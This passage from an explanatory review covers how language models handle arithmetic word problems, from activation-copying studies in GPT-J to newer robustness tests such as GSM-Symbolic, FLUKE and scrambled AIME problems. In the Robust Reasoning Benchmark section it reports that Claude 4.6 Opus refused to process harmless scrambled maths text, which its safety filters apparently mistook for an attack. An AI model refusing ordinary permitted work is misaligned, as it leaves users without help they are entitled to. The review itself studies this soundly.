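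The check in which Stolfo and colleagues removed the question is hard to interpret for a related reason. The total and direct effects would become about equal in any model that stopped giving correct answers, and removing the question also removed the unfinished statement that a number would complete. Given only that Mark has 12 trees and plants 13 more, a model is unlikely to continue with 25.

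## What later studies add from inside models and from newer tests

The 2023 framework compares a model's inputs with its outputs, so it cannot show whether anything inside the model corresponds to the correct result. In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models* (2023), Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan looked for such a component. Stolfo and Sachan had both worked on the framework.

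### Copying activations between questions

The models they examined are transformers, the standard design for language models. A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. At each token, every layer updates a list of numbers that represents what the model has computed there so far. Attention adds information from earlier tokens, while a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information already at the token and adds the result. The output of either component for a given text is its activation.

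The main experiments used GPT-J and short questions that name the operation, such as a request for the sum of 25 and 7. Each trial had four steps:

1. Put two different pairs of numbers into the same question, for example 25 and 7 (sum 32) and 11 and 9 (sum 20).
2. Run the model on the first question and record all the activations.
3. Run it on the second question, but replace the activation of one component at one token with the recorded one.
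4. Measure how far the probabilities shift from 20 towards 32.

The measure uses the same formula as the framework's relative change in confidence. Because that formula can exaggerate changes in tiny probabilities, the researchers also compared log probabilities and reached the same conclusions.

Copying had large effects in three places: the first-layer MLPs at the two numbers, the attention components of layers 11 to 18 at the last token, and the MLPs around layer 20, also at the last token. One explanation is that the early layers represent the numbers and attention carries them to the end of the question, where the late MLPs produce the result.

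To test this explanation, the researchers used pairs of questions with the same result, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. Copying a component from one question to the other should still have an effect if it carries information about the numbers, but hardly any if it carries the result, because 32 replaces 32. The late MLPs at the last token were consistent with carrying the result. Their share of the effect of all the MLPs, on a logarithmic scale, was 40.2% when the results differed and 4.4% when they matched. Layers 19 and 20 contributed most when the results differed, and layers 14 to 18 when they matched. The pattern for attention barely changed. Three other models, including LLaMA 7B, showed similar drops in the late MLPs' share.

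The late MLPs might prepare whatever number comes next, whether or not the model has to calculate it. To test this, the researchers also used questions that say how many Paul has of each of two kinds of object and ask for one of those numbers, which requires no calculation. The late MLPs' share on these questions was only 8.7%, so their role in arithmetic goes beyond producing numbers.

The activation study identifies a plausible counterpart inside the model for G, the correct result in the framework's graph. This supports the assumption that predictions depend at least partly on the result. The study does not show how the model obtains the result, because the late MLPs would carry 32 whether the model had added 25 and 7 or memorized the sum.

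The study also does not measure the unwanted arrow from the numbers to the prediction. The first-layer MLPs kept their large effect when the two questions had the same result, but a perfect calculator would show that effect too. Copying the activation for 25 into the question about 14 and 18 produces something like 25 + 18, so a perfect calculator would answer 43 instead of 32.

The questions also leave out the first half of the desired route, because the model does not have to work out the operation from a story. GPT-J may have been able to do some arithmetic but not apply it to stories, which would help explain its poor results on the framework's word problems. Another difference is that the activation study showed the model two solved examples before each question.

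The evidence is weaker for calculations with three numbers. The researchers first had to train a smaller model, Pythia 2.8B, on these questions, and it still reached only about 40% accuracy. Training raised the late MLPs' share from 13.5% to 24.7%. But the share was still 13.6% when the results matched, so these MLPs seem to carry more than the final result.

Finding where a model holds a result also reveals little about how the model computed it. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carries in long additions inside Olmo-3-7B, a model whose developers released versions from each stage of training. Simple classifiers could identify the carries from the activations. Dalton then swapped this information between matched problems, which should have changed one particular digit of the answer. For the fully trained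 version, the better of two methods produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 pairs, and the other never did. The model may spread the information across many components, Dalton may have intervened in the wrong places, or the model may not add column by column at all.

### Accuracy on altered problems

Newer tests let models write out their working and score them on how many answers they get right. AI can now do much harder mathematics than these word problems. Huawei and Xiaohongshu both announced perfect scores on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, the news agency AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* (July 2026).

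Many of the tests alter problems from GSM8K, a set of multi-step school-level word problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of them into templates and generated 50 variants of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models they tested scored lower on the variants. Gemma2-9B fell from 87% on the originals to an average of 79.1% on the variants, but GPT-4o fell only from 95% to 94.9%. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The researchers acknowledge that the drops are not statistically significant under a test that their critics prefer.

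Adding an irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. With clauses like this, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 63.1%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, scored 77.4%.

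These results are now out of date. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5, which is not one of the most advanced models, on 1,000 pairs of original and altered problems from the same set. The model solved 97.9% of the originals and 96.6% of the altered problems, a drop of 1.3 percentage points. The altered problems have been public since 2024, so the model may have seen some of them in training. Kutakh did not retest problems with irrelevant clauses added.

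Sun, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness*, did test irrelevant material. They inserted as little as one sentence and as many as twice the number already in the problem. The table shows some of their GSM8K scores, and its two middle columns are for the largest number of insertions.

| Model | Original | Irrelevant sentences without numbers | Irrelevant sentences with numbers | Question removed |
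|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 97.41% | 96.74% | 93.93% | 35.18% |
| GPT-4o | 96.28% | 95.22% | 92.16% | 36.61% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 94.09% | 90.21% | 67.32% | 35.56% |
| gemma-2-9b | 81.27% | 69.98% | 32.07% | 24.56% |
| gemma-2-2b | 63.53% | 39.58% | 11.98% | 20.17% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that models are extremely sensitive to numbers, but the sentences with and without numbers also differ in other ways. Those without numbers came from a list of 20 general facts, while those with numbers came from other GSM8K problems and so read like part of a word problem. In one example, o3 correctly worked out that Scotland had 44 unmanned ruined castles, then also totaled the payments in an unrelated offer and counted some paintball guns.

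Sun and colleagues suspect memorization because all thirteen models scored between 20% and 37% even with the question removed. Guessing the missing question could also explain many of these scores. If Josh buys a house for $80,000, spends $50,000 on repairs and raises its value by 150%, the question is probably about his profit. Without a comparison with people, or with problems written after the models' training, we can't tell from these scores whether the models memorized or guessed.

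Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) tested harder problems in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*. They scrambled the text of questions from AIME, a US mathematics competition, in 13 ways, such as reversing the letters of each word, mixing two problems together, or writing the text in a zigzag on a grid. They usually told the model how to undo the change. Accuracy fell by an average of 3% for GPT-5.4 and 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but by 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B, two smaller models that anyone can download. Claude 4.6 Opus's accuracy fell by 52%, mostly because it refused to process scrambled text. The researchers suspect that its safety filters wrongly flagged the text as an attack.

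Some of these failures have little to do with mathematics. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 99% of one year's problems when the zigzag ran horizontally but only 65% when it ran vertically. The problems were identical, so the extra errors presumably came from decoding the text. This makes the test a poor guide to how the models would handle ordinary changes of wording.

Nath, Graf and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Robustness under Executable Reasoning Constraints in Large Language Models*, came closer to the 2023 conditions by asking for a final answer with no written working. They gave five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, algebra problems written as stories, as equations and as equations in words. With the equations, a model doesn't have to extract the operations from a story. The models often got one form of a problem right and another wrong, but the overall differences in accuracy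 were modest. Some of the models may still have reasoned in hidden text before answering.

### Size and post-training

The 2023 experiments left it unclear how much of the Davinci models' advantage came from size and how much from post-training (the training after pre-training, including instruction tuning). The newer tests mostly compare models that differ in both, so the gap between GPT-5.4 and Nemotron-7B, for example, could come from either.

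Otmakhova, Truong and colleagues (2025) compared model sizes more cleanly in *FLUKE*. They edited GSM8K problems in 13 ways, such as introducing spelling mistakes or rewriting the story in dialect, and counted how often a model's answer changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. This happened in 10.8% of cases for the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, 4.2% for the 70-billion version and 5.5% for the 405-billion version. The middle model was clearly more stable than the smallest, and size had also helped between the 7-billion and 30-billion versions of LLaMA in 2023, but the largest model was no more stable than the middle one.

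Edits that introduced a negation, many of which change the correct answer, remained hard at every size, with rates of 22%, 17% and 18%. Reasoning models did better, with 7% for GPT-5 and 9% for DeepSeek-R1. This suggests that training models to reason before they answer helps, although these two models differ from the Llamas in many other ways.

Golikov and colleagues also asked models to solve several unscrambled problems in one response. All the downloadable models they tested, from 7 to 120 billion parameters, did worse on the last problem than when they had only one to solve.

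In *Correlation or Causation*, Fu, Bao and colleagues (2025) studied post-training with a different causal graph, in which the instruction should determine the written working and the working should determine the answer. When they replaced the models' working with random steps, GPT-4's accuracy on addition problems barely changed, from 99.8% to 99.4%, while DeepSeek-R1's fell from 99.6% to 27.8%. They found that reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers brought models closer to this ideal graph, while instruction tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback moved them away from it.

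This seems to count against the suggestion by Stolfo, Jin and colleagues that human feedback might improve robustness, but ideal behavior differs between the two graphs. Random working does not change the correct result of an addition, so by the 2023 definition GPT-4 was the robust model here and DeepSeek-R1 was not. Fu and colleagues studied whether a model relies on its working, and a model can rely on it heavily and still reach the wrong answer.

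Dalton followed one model through three stages of post-training, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. The carries could be read from the activations about equally well after the first and last stages, but the written working changed. When Dalton gave each version the working of the others, all three answered most accurately with working from the final version. That version's advantage seems to have come from writing more useful steps, since the earlier versions could use those steps about as well.

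If this holds for other models, the 2023 experiments would miss much of what reinforcement learning improves, because they did not let models write out their steps. But the evidence comes from a single 7-billion-parameter model doing addition. Each training stage also used both different data and a different method, so the comparison cannot separate their effects. It also doesn't test the effect of model size.

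### Accuracy drops and causal effects

A drop in accuracy combines failures that the 2023 measures separate. Suppose a model correctly answers 25 when Mark has 12 trees and plants 13, and the numbers then change to 20 and 11. If the model still answers 25, it is not sensitive to the change. If it answers 32, it has responded to the new numbers but made a mistake. GSM-Symbolic counts both answers as wrong without distinguishing between them.

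Tests that insert irrelevant sentences or scramble the text never change the correct answer, so they can measure robustness but not sensitivity. Some edits in FLUKE change the correct answer and others do not, but Otmakhova and colleagues score only whether an answer is right, so their totals do not show how often a model repeated its old answer when it should have changed it.

An overall drop in accuracy can also hide changes that cancel out. In Kutakh's test, Claude Haiku 4.5 solved the original but failed the variant for 18 problems, and solved only the variant for 5. A model with 118 such losses and 105 gains would have had the same 1.3-point drop.

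When the correct answer stays the same, accuracy puts upper and lower limits on the direct effect. The score of o3 fell by about 3.5 points with the most number-filled sentences, so its answer changed in at least 3.5% of the problems. It must have been right both times in at least 91.3% of them, so its answer changed in at most 8.7%. For gemma-2-2b, the same calculation gives a range of 51.6% to 100%. Some of these changes may be noise, because Sun and colleagues had the models choose their words partly at random, so a model may answer the same question differently on a second try.

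The 2023 measures avoid this noise by using token probabilities, but Stolfo, Jin and colleagues mostly relied on answers that fit in one token, which rules out written working. The change in prediction is easier to adapt to written working because it needs only final answers. Researchers could sample several responses to each problem, as Matton and colleagues did, and compare how often the answers change when the correct result changes and when it stays the same. The second case would require pairs of problems with the same result, such as 12 + 13 and 10 + 15. Neither Mirzadeh and colleagues nor Kutakh kept the result fixed when they changed the numbers, so their tests have no counterpart to the direct effect of the operands.
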